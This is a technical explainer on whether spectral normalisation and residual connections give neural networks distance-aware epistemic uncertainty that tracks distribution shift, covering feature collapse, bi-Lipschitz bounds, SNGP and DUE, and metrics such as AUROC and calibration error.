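# Epistemic uncertainty from spectral normalisation and residual connections, and whether it tracks distribution shift

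## What epistemic uncertainty is and how a network can miss unfamiliar inputs

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A neural network has a lot of it where its training data were sparse. For example, a skin-lesion classifier trained on one clinic's photographs has little basis for a prediction when the camera changes or a patient has a condition the clinic never photographed. Engineers would like each prediction to come with an uncertainty score that rises in such cases, so that a person can take over.

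Established ways of computing that number need several networks, or many runs of the same one. Mostly since 2020, researchers have proposed methods that need less computation because they use one network with fixed weights and usually one forward pass (a single run of the input through the network). Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, grouped these as deterministic uncertainty methods. Several of the best known limit the size of the network's weights, keep connections that carry the input past each block of layers, and then measure how far the network's internal representation of a new input lies from those of the training data. Researchers hope that this distance tracks distribution shift, which is any difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use. Inputs from a source unlike the training data are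 called out-of-distribution, or OOD, and other inputs are called in-distribution.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty, the counterpart of epistemic uncertainty, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. A newcomer to a town has both kinds of uncertainty about the bus to work. Her uncertainty about how long the ride usually takes is epistemic, because a few weeks of commuting will teach her. However often she rides, she still won't know whether tomorrow's bus will hit a red light at every crossing, which is aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 as an example of aleatoric uncertainty in image recognition.

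*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) defines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty more exactly, using p(y|x), the true probability of label y for input x. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain if we knew p(y|x) perfectly, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about p(y|x) itself.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which inputs are available, though. A live traffic feed would make tomorrow's bus more predictable, and *JUCAL* (2026) notes more generally that measuring additional attributes of the input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The source of the data matters too. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some non-aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data one collects from the deployment distribution, although a single observation obtained another way removes it.

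For single-network methods, the most useful definition of epistemic uncertainty is operational. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) defines it at an input x as a quantity that is high when x is new and falls once x is added to the training set and the model is updated. Distance to the training data behaves this way, which is the main reason for using it as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty.

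### Why softmax confidence ignores distance from the data

A classifier reduces its input to a vector of numbers, called features, which it passes to its output layer. For a feature vector h, the output layer gives each class k a score z_k = w_k·h + b_k, where w_k and b_k are learned. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. With two classes, the probability of class 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))). The difference z₁ − z₂ is zero on the decision boundary, positive on the class 1 side and negative on the other, and its size is proportional to the distance of h from the boundary. The formula for the probability does not include the location of the training data.

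Suppose there is one feature h, the boundary is at h = 0, the two classes cluster around −2 and 2, and z₁ − z₂ = 2h. A typical member of class 1, at h = 2, gets a confidence of 98.2%. An input at h = 10, five times as far from the boundary and with no training data near it, gets 99.9999998%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this behaviour is general for networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero), including networks with residual layers. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear on each. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region and never leaves it. Within that region, the gaps between class scores grow without limit for almost every direction, so the confidence in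 one class tends to 1. The theorem requires only a mild condition on the weights, but it also requires unbounded inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so for images the theorem explains the tendency towards high confidence but does not guarantee it.

In practice, softmax outputs on unfamiliar inputs are more erratic than uniformly confident. Mukhoti and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and found that the softmax entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) of the same OOD input could be low, high or in between, depending on the network.

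### Features, feature collapse and residual connections

An obvious fix is to ignore the decision boundary and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. This works only if unfamiliar inputs get features unlike those of the training data, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. A network can map clearly different inputs to nearly the same features, which is called feature collapse.

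Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with a simple classification problem. Each input has two attributes, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped at random, so the best possible classifier uses only x₁. The input (1, 1000) is extremely unusual because its x₂ is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. But a network whose only feature is x₁ gives it the feature value 1, the same value as the ordinary input (1, 0), so no score computed from the features can distinguish the two.

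Whether a score should separate inputs that differ only in x₂ depends on what x₂ measures. It presumably should if x₂ is a blood reading, but ignoring x₂ is correct if it is the temperature on a distant planet, which is the paper's example. The training data cannot settle which case applies, and forcing a network to stay sensitive to x₂ may reduce accuracy when x₂ is irrelevant.

The same thing happens with photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on only airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, since the network had never needed to tell the two apart. A distance score on these features gave a random dog image a higher score than a random image from the familiar classes with probability 0.537, where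 guessing gives 0.5.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + g(x) instead of g(x). In the two-attribute problem, a plain block with g(x) = (x₁, 0) maps both (1, 0) and (1, 1000) to (1, 0). Adding a residual connection changes the outputs to (2, 0) and (2, 1000), preserving the unusual second attribute. But the block can still learn g(x) = (x₁, −x₂), which cancels the second attribute and maps both inputs to (2, 0). Residual connections alone are therefore not enough to keep different inputs distinct, and the ResNet-18 that confused dogs with cats has them.

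A residual block, which outputs x + g(x), also needs a limit on g. Spectral normalisation rescales a weight matrix so that its largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector, does not exceed a chosen bound c. If g always changes by less than its input does, it cannot cancel the residual path. The aim is a bi-Lipschitz feature map, meaning one that neither shrinks nor stretches any distance by more than fixed factors. SNGP and DDU, two of the main single-network methods, both combine spectral normalisation with residual connections.

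Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrated feature collapse in two dimensions in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained networks to separate two round clusters, then passed a grid of unrelated points through each network. The unconstrained network collapsed the plane onto a single line and mapped a marked point from an area with no training data onto one of the classes. The network with residual connections and spectral normalisation preserved the relative distances between points.

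Some descriptions of these methods use the term "weight normalisation" loosely for spectral normalisation. The 2016 technique with that name is different. It rewrites each weight vector as a length times a direction to speed up training, and it does not limit the length.

### The methods used for comparison

Softmax entropy is the baseline that takes the least compute, since it needs only the ordinary forward pass. It is defined as −Σ p_k log p_k over the class probabilities p_k and is largest when all classes are equally likely. It increases with ambiguity between known classes, so it mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

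Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the same input through the network many times and compares the outputs. It still requires training and storing only one network, but prediction requires one forward pass per sample. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues used 50 samples per input in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022).

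A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Training time, memory and prediction time grow in proportion to the number of networks. Mukhoti and colleagues compared their method with ensembles of five.

The probabilities from several networks can be used to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the sum of two terms. The first is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network, which measures epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the networks. For example, if two networks both give each of two classes a probability of 0.5, the averaged prediction has one bit of entropy and the disagreement is zero, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one network gives the first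 class a probability of 1 and the other gives the second class a probability of 1, the averaged prediction still has one bit of entropy, but all of it comes from disagreement, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

Ensembles are a strong baseline, but their uncertainty estimates are a poor substitute for the true uncertainty. When all members extrapolate in the same way, they agree even on inputs far from the training data. On a toy problem of two interlocking crescents, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) found that a deep ensemble was uncertain only along the decision boundary.

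### Three meanings of "tracks distribution shift"

Researchers make three different claims with this phrase.

The weakest sense in which uncertainty can track distribution shift is separation, which means the uncertainty score is higher on an unfamiliar dataset than on a familiar one. In a typical experiment, researchers train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and check whether photographs of house numbers score higher than CIFAR-10's test images.

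If an uncertainty score tracks the severity of a shift, it should rise as that shift gets stronger. CIFAR-10-C, for instance, applies 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels each, and the score should rise with the level of each corruption.

Error ranking is the claim that, under shift, wrong predictions get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. This property is needed when the scores are used to decide which predictions to pass to a human. It is informative only when the classifier gets some answers right, as with blurred photographs of known classes, because every prediction on an input from a new class is wrong.

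Jaeger and colleagues complained that much of the work on OOD detection claims to be about catching a classifier's mistakes but tests only how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In their example, a classifier trained on apes and bears is shown a kind of ape that was not in its training set. If it correctly predicts "ape", a high uncertainty score does well on a separation test, but a low one does well on a test of how well scores rank errors. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) formalise this difference in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. The best possible score for separation is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the density of the unfamiliar inputs at x divided by that of the familiar ones, which does not depend on the classifier's predictions.

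The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The scores below are made-up examples for a cat-and-dog classifier.

| Input | Prediction | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo 1 | right | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Clear photo 2 | right | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Slightly blurred photo 1 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.60 |
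| Slightly blurred photo 2 | right | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Heavily blurred photo 1 | wrong | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Heavily blurred photo 2 | right | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Airplane 1 | no right answer | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Airplane 2 | no right answer | 0.95 | 0.22 |

Score A passes on separation, with an AUROC of 1, because both airplanes score higher than both clear photos. It also passes on severity, since its average rises from 0.125 to 0.35 to 0.625 as the blur increases. But it does worse than chance on error ranking. Among the four blurred photos, a wrong prediction scores higher than a right one in only one of four pairings, for an AUROC of 0.25. Score B has an AUROC of 0.25 on separation and 1 on error ranking.

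Pooling clear and blurred photos can hide this failure. Adding the two clear photos to the error-ranking comparison raises score A's result from 0.25 to 0.625 because they have low scores and correct predictions, but score A still orders the blurred photos no better than before. Postels and colleagues report both a figure pooled over all severities and curves for each severity, and the curves are the stricter evidence. They found that deterministic methods competitive at OOD detection often ranked errors worse than Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles did.

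### What each metric answers

AUROC measures separation when the positives are OOD inputs, and error ranking when the positives are wrong predictions. Papers report both under the same name, so an "AUROC of 0.9" means little unless the paper specifies the positives. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method that alters the classifier also alters the set of errors. It can therefore raise its error-ranking AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added mistakes are easy to spot.

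AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, can be used for the same two questions and is more sensitive to false alarms. Recall is the share of positives that a threshold catches, precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. Suppose 10 unfamiliar inputs arrive among 1,000 familiar ones, and a threshold flags 9 of the 10 along with 100 of the 1,000. Catching 90% at a false-alarm rate of 10% looks respectable on an ROC curve, but only 9 of the 109 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. A random score has an AUPR equal to the share of positives, so AUPR values from test sets with different shares of positives are not comparable.

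Expected calibration error measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A common version, used in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), sorts predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. A bin with 80% confidence and 60% accuracy contributes a gap of 0.2. On shifted data, this shows whether the probabilities have become overconfident, but it doesn't settle any of the three claims about tracking shift. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, note that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated even if it ignores its input and always reports how common each class is.

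Expected calibration error doesn't apply to a distance or a density, since neither is a probability. Postels and colleagues therefore use "calibration" to mean how well a score separates right predictions from wrong ones. When they call a method poorly calibrated under shift, they mean that its score separates the two poorly on shifted data.

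## Theory: when normalised weights and residual paths preserve distance

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced SNGP in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, which gives the main theoretical case for combining spectral normalisation with residual connections. They argue that a safe predictor has to judge whether an input resembles its training data, then use a theorem about residual networks to show when features keep enough information about distance for that judgement. The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but networks trained in practice break most of them.

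### Why a safe prediction depends on familiarity

Suppose developers train a chatbot only on weather questions, but its users can type anything. The chatbot can learn how labels depend on inputs within the training domain (the set of inputs that the training data cover). Outside that domain, the data carry no information about the labels unless we assume that the same patterns continue.

Liu and colleagues make no such assumption and treat prediction as a game. The model assigns a probability to each label, and then an opponent, "nature", picks the true probabilities that maximise the model's expected loss. The minimax prediction has the smallest worst-case loss. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

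The Brier score is such a rule. It adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the label that occurred and 0 for the others. With two labels, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if the second label occurs, while (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 whichever label occurs.

The same reasoning works for K labels. Any prediction other than the uniform one gives some label k a probability p_k below 1/K. When label k occurs, the Brier score is 1 − 2p_k + Σp_j². The sum Σp_j² is at least 1/K, so the score is greater than 1 − 1/K, the score of the uniform prediction for every label. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a wider family of scoring rules that includes the log loss.

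Inside the training domain, the model can keep the prediction it has learned, p_in(y|x). If q(x) is the probability that x belongs to the domain, the best overall prediction is

p(y|x) = q(x) · p_in(y|x) + (1 − q(x)) / K.

For example, if a two-label model is 95% confident but the input has a 20% chance of belonging to the domain (q(x) = 0.2), the safest confidence is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 59%. Because the formula depends on q(x), a model with no estimate of it cannot make the safest prediction. The proof assumes the true q(x) is known, so it shows why an estimate is necessary but does not provide one.

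The minimax argument depends on the assumption that inputs outside the domain can have any labels. That is reasonable for a football question sent to a weather chatbot, but far too pessimistic for a blurred photograph of a cat. In the same paper, an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 classified 72.9% of corrupted test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The argument therefore supports separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but it gives no reason to expect good error ranking under moderate shift, because it treats every input outside the domain as equally unpredictable.

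### Which distance from the training data?

Liu and colleagues propose distance as a way to estimate q(x). They call a model distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty is u(x) = v(d(x)), where v is a monotonic function and d(x) is the mean squared distance from x to the training inputs x′:

d(x) = E‖x − x′‖².

This definition doesn't capture what they want. If μ is the mean of the training inputs, expanding the square gives

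d(x) = ‖x − μ‖² + E‖x′ − μ‖².

The cross term vanishes because x′ − μ averages to zero, and the last term is the same for every x. So d(x) depends only on the distance to the centre of the data, whether or not there are any data there. Suppose half the training inputs are at −2 and half at 2. Then d(x) = x² + 4, which is 8 at the training inputs and 4 at x = 0, in the middle of the gap. An uncertainty score that increased with d(x) would be lowest in the gap.

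The paper's example of a distance-aware model is a Gaussian process, whose variance does not always increase with d(x). A Gaussian process predicts a function's value at a new input from that input's similarity to the training inputs, and its variance returns to a fixed starting value far from all of them. With a starting variance of 1, the similarity exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), and one noise-free training point each at −2 and 2, the variance is 0 at both training points and 0.96 at x = 0, the reverse of the order that d(x) gives. Distance to the nearest training input is a better definition because it is 0 at the training points and 2 at x = 0. The rest of the theory still holds under this definition because it concerns distances between pairs of inputs.

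To make a whole network distance aware, Liu and colleagues use an output layer whose uncertainty increases with distance between features (a Gaussian process, in SNGP) and require the feature map h to be bi-Lipschitz. With fixed factors A > 0 and B, every pair of inputs must satisfy

A‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ B‖x − x′‖.

If the nearest training input is at distance d from x, the nearest training features are at a distance between Ad and Bd from h(x), so an input far from the data cannot have the same features as a training example.

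Keeping inputs in order of distance is harder. An input twice as far from the training data as another can still have features closer to the training features. The order is guaranteed only when one input is more than B/A times as far away as the other. This ratio, called the distortion, affects whether a score rises steadily as a shift gets worse.

### Spectral normalisation step by step

A function g is α-Lipschitz if ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ α‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the smallest such α is the largest singular value of W, called its spectral norm. Adding a bias doesn't change distances and applying a ReLU never increases them, so ReLU(Wx + b) is also α-Lipschitz for that α.

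Computing the spectral norm exactly after every training step would be slow, so implementations estimate it by power iteration:

1. Start with a vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv. Its length is the current estimate, λ.
3. Multiply Wv by the transpose of W, rescale the result to length 1, use it as the new v and go back to step 2.

Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. If λ is greater than the chosen bound c, the algorithm replaces W with cW/λ. Otherwise it leaves W unchanged.

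The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. With v = (1, 0) as the starting vector, the first estimate of the largest singular value is the length of (2, 1), about 2.236. The next two estimates are 2.984 and 2.9998. With c = 0.9 and λ = 3, normalisation multiplies every entry of W by 0.3, which gives the rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6) and singular values of 0.9 and 0.3.

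The estimates approach 3 from below because the matrix cannot stretch a vector of length 1 by more than its spectral norm. Stopping too early therefore leaves the rescaled matrix with too large a norm. For example, multiplying by 0.9/2.236 instead of 0.9/3 gives a spectral norm of 1.21 instead of 0.9. In practice the error is usually small, since implementations reuse v from one training step to the next and the weights change slowly. Liu and colleagues found one iteration per step sufficient.

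Normalisation also multiplied both singular values by the same 0.3. It limits how large the largest can be but doesn't keep the smallest above zero. Any protection against feature collapse must therefore come from combining normalisation with the residual connection.

### The bi-Lipschitz guarantee

Let a residual block compute h(x) = x + g(x), where g is α-Lipschitz with α < 1, and take two inputs a distance D apart. The difference between their outputs is

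h(x) − h(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′)).

The first bracket has length D and the second has length at most αD. Their sum is longest when they point the same way and shortest when they point in opposite directions, so its length lies between (1 − α)D and (1 + α)D. A second block multiplies these limits by the same factors. After L − 1 blocks, the distance between the features lies between (1 − α)^(L−1) and (1 + α)^(L−1) times the distance between the inputs.

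For four blocks (L = 5), the factors are:

| α | Lower factor | Upper factor | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 5.0625 | 81 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 13.0321 | 130,321 |
| 1 | 0 | 16 | unlimited |

Even with α = 0.5, the theorem guarantees one input a greater feature distance than another only if it is more than 81 times as far from the data. With α = 0.9, even the guarantee against collapse is very weak. Four blocks with g(x) = (0.9x₁, −0.9x₂) map the earlier inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000), where only the first attribute matters for the label, to about (13.03, 0) and (13.03, 0.1). The distance between them shrinks from 1,000 to 0.1, while the distance between (0, 0) and (1, 0) grows from 1 to about 13. The Wide ResNet in SNGP has 12 residual blocks, so its lower factor at α = 0.9 is 10⁻¹².

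These factors describe the worst case, in which every block opposes its residual path as strongly as it can in the same direction. A trained network may preserve distance much better, but that improvement comes from what it learned and is not guaranteed by the theorem.

The guarantee fails at α = 1, because g(x) = −x is 1-Lipschitz and the residual block x + g(x) then maps every input to zero. Liu and colleagues include α = 1 in their theorem, but their proof assumes α < 1.

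Without the residual path, each block computes only g(x), and only the upper limit on how distances scale, α^(L−1), still holds. A block that gives the same output for every input satisfies this limit. Normalising a plain network can encourage collapse, since four layers with α = 0.5 shrink every distance to at most a sixteenth of its original size. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) attributes most of the protection against feature collapse in its experiments to the residual connections.

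### Bounds above 1

SNGP's Wide ResNet uses c = 6. DUE, from van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2021 paper on feature collapse, uses c = 3. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that earlier work typically used values between 3 and 6. The theorem gives no information about the lower factor at any of these settings.

Collapse is then easy to construct, because two weight layers with a ReLU between them can compute g(x) = −x on any bounded set of inputs. The first layer adds a bias large enough to keep every value positive, and the second removes the bias and reverses the sign. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so a bound of 3 or 6 doesn't change them. A bound this loose therefore allows collapse, though it doesn't cause it. A Wide ResNet block has two convolutional layers, and with c = 6 on each, g could stretch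 distances by a factor of up to 36.

The bounds are loose to preserve accuracy. Liu and colleagues recommend trying 0.9, 1, 2 and so on, and keeping the smallest value that preserves the original model's predictive performance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose 3 in a similar way. Small bounds push each block towards the identity and restrict what the network can represent. In one dimension, a block x + g(x) with α < 1 always slopes upwards, so no stack of such blocks can compute f(x) = −x. A classifier also benefits from mapping different pictures of cats to similar features, which a strong lower bound on distance makes harder.

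Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, trained a version of SNGP that meets the theorem's condition within each group of four blocks. They kept c below 1 and removed batch normalisation. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.7% with c = 0.95 and 62.7% with c = 0.35, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 95.9% for SNGP with c = 6. Removing batch normalisation also makes deep networks harder to train, so the comparison overstates the effect of the bound alone, but practitioners are unlikely to accept such a loss.

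The theorem applies even less to text. Liu and colleagues added SNGP to BERT, a pre-trained language model, with c = 0.95, but normalised only one dense layer, which is near the output and has no residual connection. They did not normalise the transformer layers because they judged that pre-training had already made BERT good at preserving distances, and that more regularisation might harm its predictions.

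### Convolutions and batch normalisation

Even the stated value of c can be misleading in an image network. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. The relevant spectral norm is that of the matrix representing this operation on the whole image. Because that matrix is enormous, one shortcut is to rearrange the kernel into a small matrix and normalise that instead. A 3-by-3 kernel with all nine weights equal to 1/3 has a spectral norm of 1 when written as a row of nine numbers. But on a uniformly grey area, the convolution triples the input, because each output adds up nine equal values, each multiplied by 1/3.

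For kernels larger than 1-by-1, DUE uses power iteration with the convolution itself, which is more faithful but gives only a lower bound on the true norm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their normalisation doesn't precisely control the norm of convolutions, and suggest this is one reason convolutional layers need larger values of c than dense layers.

Batch normalisation is a bigger gap in the theory. For each channel of a feature map, it subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift. Distances in that channel therefore change by a factor of |γ|/s, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest such factor over all channels. If γ = 1 and s = 0.1, distances in the channel grow tenfold.

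Batch normalisation can completely cancel spectral normalisation when it directly follows a convolution. Multiplying the convolution's weights by 0.3 also multiplies the standard deviation of its output, s, by 0.3, and dividing by the smaller s restores the original output. In 15 Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalisation, van Amersfoort and colleagues found Lipschitz constants of up to about 12 in the batch normalisation layers, which scaled 95% of the channels by a factor above 1.

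DUE corrects for this by bounding the batch normalisation layers too. When a layer's largest |γ|/s exceeds the bound, DUE scales down all of its γ values by the same factor, so that the largest |γ|/s equals the bound. This gives the whole network a finite upper factor. SNGP does not, because it normalises only the convolutions. DUE still does not protect the lower factor, because its bound of 3 is above 1.

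Smith and colleagues tried to keep the Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation inside the blocks below 1, but found the networks difficult to train. They moved batch normalisation between the blocks instead, where it can still rescale distances but no longer affects whether g is weaker than the residual path.

### Downsampling

The proof of the bi-Lipschitz theorem also requires the feature map to have as many outputs as inputs, because a block can add x to g(x) only if they have the same dimension. But image classifiers reduce the dimension of their input. For example, DUE's Wide ResNet turns a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, into 640 features.

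Smith and colleagues prove that no function from n dimensions to fewer than n can be bi-Lipschitz, whatever its weights. A bi-Lipschitz function is continuous and never maps two different inputs to the same output. Brouwer's invariance of domain, a classical result in topology, shows that no such function can reduce the number of dimensions.

Close to a single image, the feature map is approximately linear and acts like a matrix with 640 rows and 3,072 columns. Such a matrix maps at least 2,432 independent directions to zero. Someone could change the image slightly in one of these directions, recompute the matrix, and take another small step in a similar direction. Over a path of fixed length, the total change in the features shrinks in proportion to the step size, so the image can move a long way while its features barely change.

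This theorem concerns all possible inputs, but natural photographs occupy only a small part of pixel space, so a network could keep photographs apart while collapsing patterns of noise that no camera would produce. Liu and colleagues similarly cite work showing that a map can approximately preserve distances despite a large reduction in dimension. But this defence is weakest for unfamiliar inputs, where epistemic uncertainty matters most, because they need not resemble the photographs for which the network preserves distance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues list downsampling among DUE's limitations and say that its practical implications need more study.

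### Preserving pixel distance may not help

Even a perfect guarantee would apply to the Euclidean distance between inputs, which for images is measured between their pixel values. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it by √3072 × 0.1 ≈ 5.5. Changing a 5-by-5 patch by 0.6 in all three colours moves it by √75 × 0.6 ≈ 5.2. The brighter image is further from the original, even though it shows the same thing and the patch could hide an animal's face.

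Liu and colleagues argue that the bi-Lipschitz condition usually leads features to preserve a meaningful distance. They say the upper bound keeps the features from changing too much when pixels change in meaningless ways, and the lower bound ensures that they change when the input changes in meaningful ways. But both bounds apply to every change, so the lower bound also makes the features respond to a change of lighting, and the upper bound also limits their response to a change of subject. Their theorem allows any "suitable" distance on the inputs, but capping the largest singular value of W limits stretching only in Euclidean distance. A distance based on similarity in meaning would need a different way to enforce the bound.

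Van Amersfoort and colleagues' reason for using a neural network's features is that pixel distance has limited meaning. Useful features therefore have to depart from pixel distance, but not so far that they collapse. Preserving distance too closely can also do harm. Charpentier and colleagues found that bi-Lipschitz constraints made networks trained on black-and-white digits less accurate on coloured ones. They suggest that the constraint forced the features to include colour, which was irrelevant to the task.

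### Low-frequency distance

Smith and colleagues offer a different explanation for why these methods might work despite downsampling. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves describe fine texture and sharp edges. They propose that residual networks approximately preserve distance between the low-frequency parts of images, even though they cannot preserve distance between whole images.

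A downsampling layer is equivalent to an ordinary operation followed by a step that discards pixels. A convolution with stride 2 is the same as an ordinary convolution followed by keeping every second pixel in each direction. If the network filters out high frequencies before discarding pixels, only those frequencies are lost. Without the filter, keeping every second pixel turns both the row 1, −1, 1, −1 and the constant row 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1, 1. This confusion of a high frequency with a low one is called aliasing. A network with two stride-2 layers shrinks the image fourfold in each direction, so frequencies up to a quarter of the original maximum can survive.

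We still need to show that the residual blocks themselves preserve low-frequency distance. Convolutions scale each frequency separately, so they cannot move content from one frequency to another. Batch normalisation scales all frequencies in a channel equally, apart from the constant part. But ReLUs mix frequencies, because setting some pixels to zero creates new edges.

Smith and colleagues therefore require the difference between the two images to be low-frequency dominant, meaning that the low-frequency band contains more of the difference than any other band of the same width. They prove that if this holds at the input to each ReLU and g is α-Lipschitz with α < 1, a block keeps the low-frequency distance above some positive fraction of its previous value. The proof applies the earlier bi-Lipschitz argument to filtered images. To extend the result to a whole network, they have to assume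 that the differences between feature maps stay low-frequency dominant throughout.

However, the theorem is false as stated, as a four-pixel example shows. Let x = (1, 1, 1, −0.9) and y = (0, 0, 0, 0), and suppose the network later averages the four pixels into one. The lowest frequency of x − y is its sum, 2.1, and the other three frequencies each have magnitude 1.9, so the difference is low-frequency dominant. Now let g(x) = −0.7 · ReLU(x), which is 0.7-Lipschitz. The residual block x + g(x) maps x to (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.9), whose sum is zero, and leaves y at zero, so x and y are identical after averaging. The error is in the proof's step about ReLUs, which combines the magnitudes of the frequency components without accounting for cancellation between them.

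The frequency account is therefore a hypothesis to test on trained networks, and measurements mostly support it. Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The dominance condition held for 66% to 86% of the inputs they tested, depending on the dataset, but for fewer than 20% in some intermediate layers. They also checked directly whether g reduced the low-frequency distance between pairs of images, as it must for the block to avoid cancelling that distance. With bounds below 1, g did so for every pair tested, in every block and on all three datasets.

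Smith and colleagues found exceptions with looser bounds. On MNIST with a bound of 6, g reduced the low-frequency distance for only 55% of pairs in the first block. They could not explain why networks with bounds above 1 often violated the condition early in training but later satisfied it for most pairs.

On CIFAR-10, there were no exceptions with spectral normalisation at bounds of 3, 6 or 9, or without it. If unnormalised networks pass the test just as well, low-frequency preservation cannot explain what normalisation adds on that dataset. The images in each test also came from the same dataset as the training images, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. Passing the test means only that some low-frequency distance remains, and that distance could be very small.

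Smith and colleagues then searched for collapse. Their algorithm starts from a CIFAR-10 image and repeatedly generates a small random step, removes the part that would move the features further from their starting point, and applies the rest. With a bound of 0.9, it moved images by 4.47 on average while their features moved by 0.89. Without normalisation, the features moved by 0.67. The advantage for normalisation is modest, and it is uncertain because the two networks' features may not be on the same scale.

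The features moved even less when the search was restricted to low-frequency changes, which the network should preserve best according to the theory. With the bound of 0.9, they moved by 0.63, compared with 0.90 for high-frequency changes of about the same size. Placing a low-pass filter after every residual block prevented the algorithm from finding low-frequency changes that the features barely reflected, but it greatly reduced accuracy. It therefore seems that the network commonly preserves low-frequency changes among ordinary images, but that a deliberate search can find exceptions.

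### Designs that set both bounds directly

Bounding each layer separately is stricter than necessary. The spectral norm limits g equally in every direction, but only the part of g that opposes the residual path can cause collapse. For example, a bound below 1 rules out g(x) = 5x, even though x + 5x = 6x keeps all inputs apart.

Wang and colleagues use this in BiLipNet. Its main layers compute F(x) = μx + H(x), with the weights inside H constructed jointly so that

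⟨F(x) − F(x′), x − x′⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x′‖².

In words, moving the input moves the output at least μ times as far in the same direction, which implies a lower factor of μ. The construction also guarantees an upper factor ν. Between these layers, BiLipNet places orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input and leave every distance unchanged. As in a residual network, the whole network's lower and upper factors are the products of its layers' factors, but each layer can represent more functions within the same limits.

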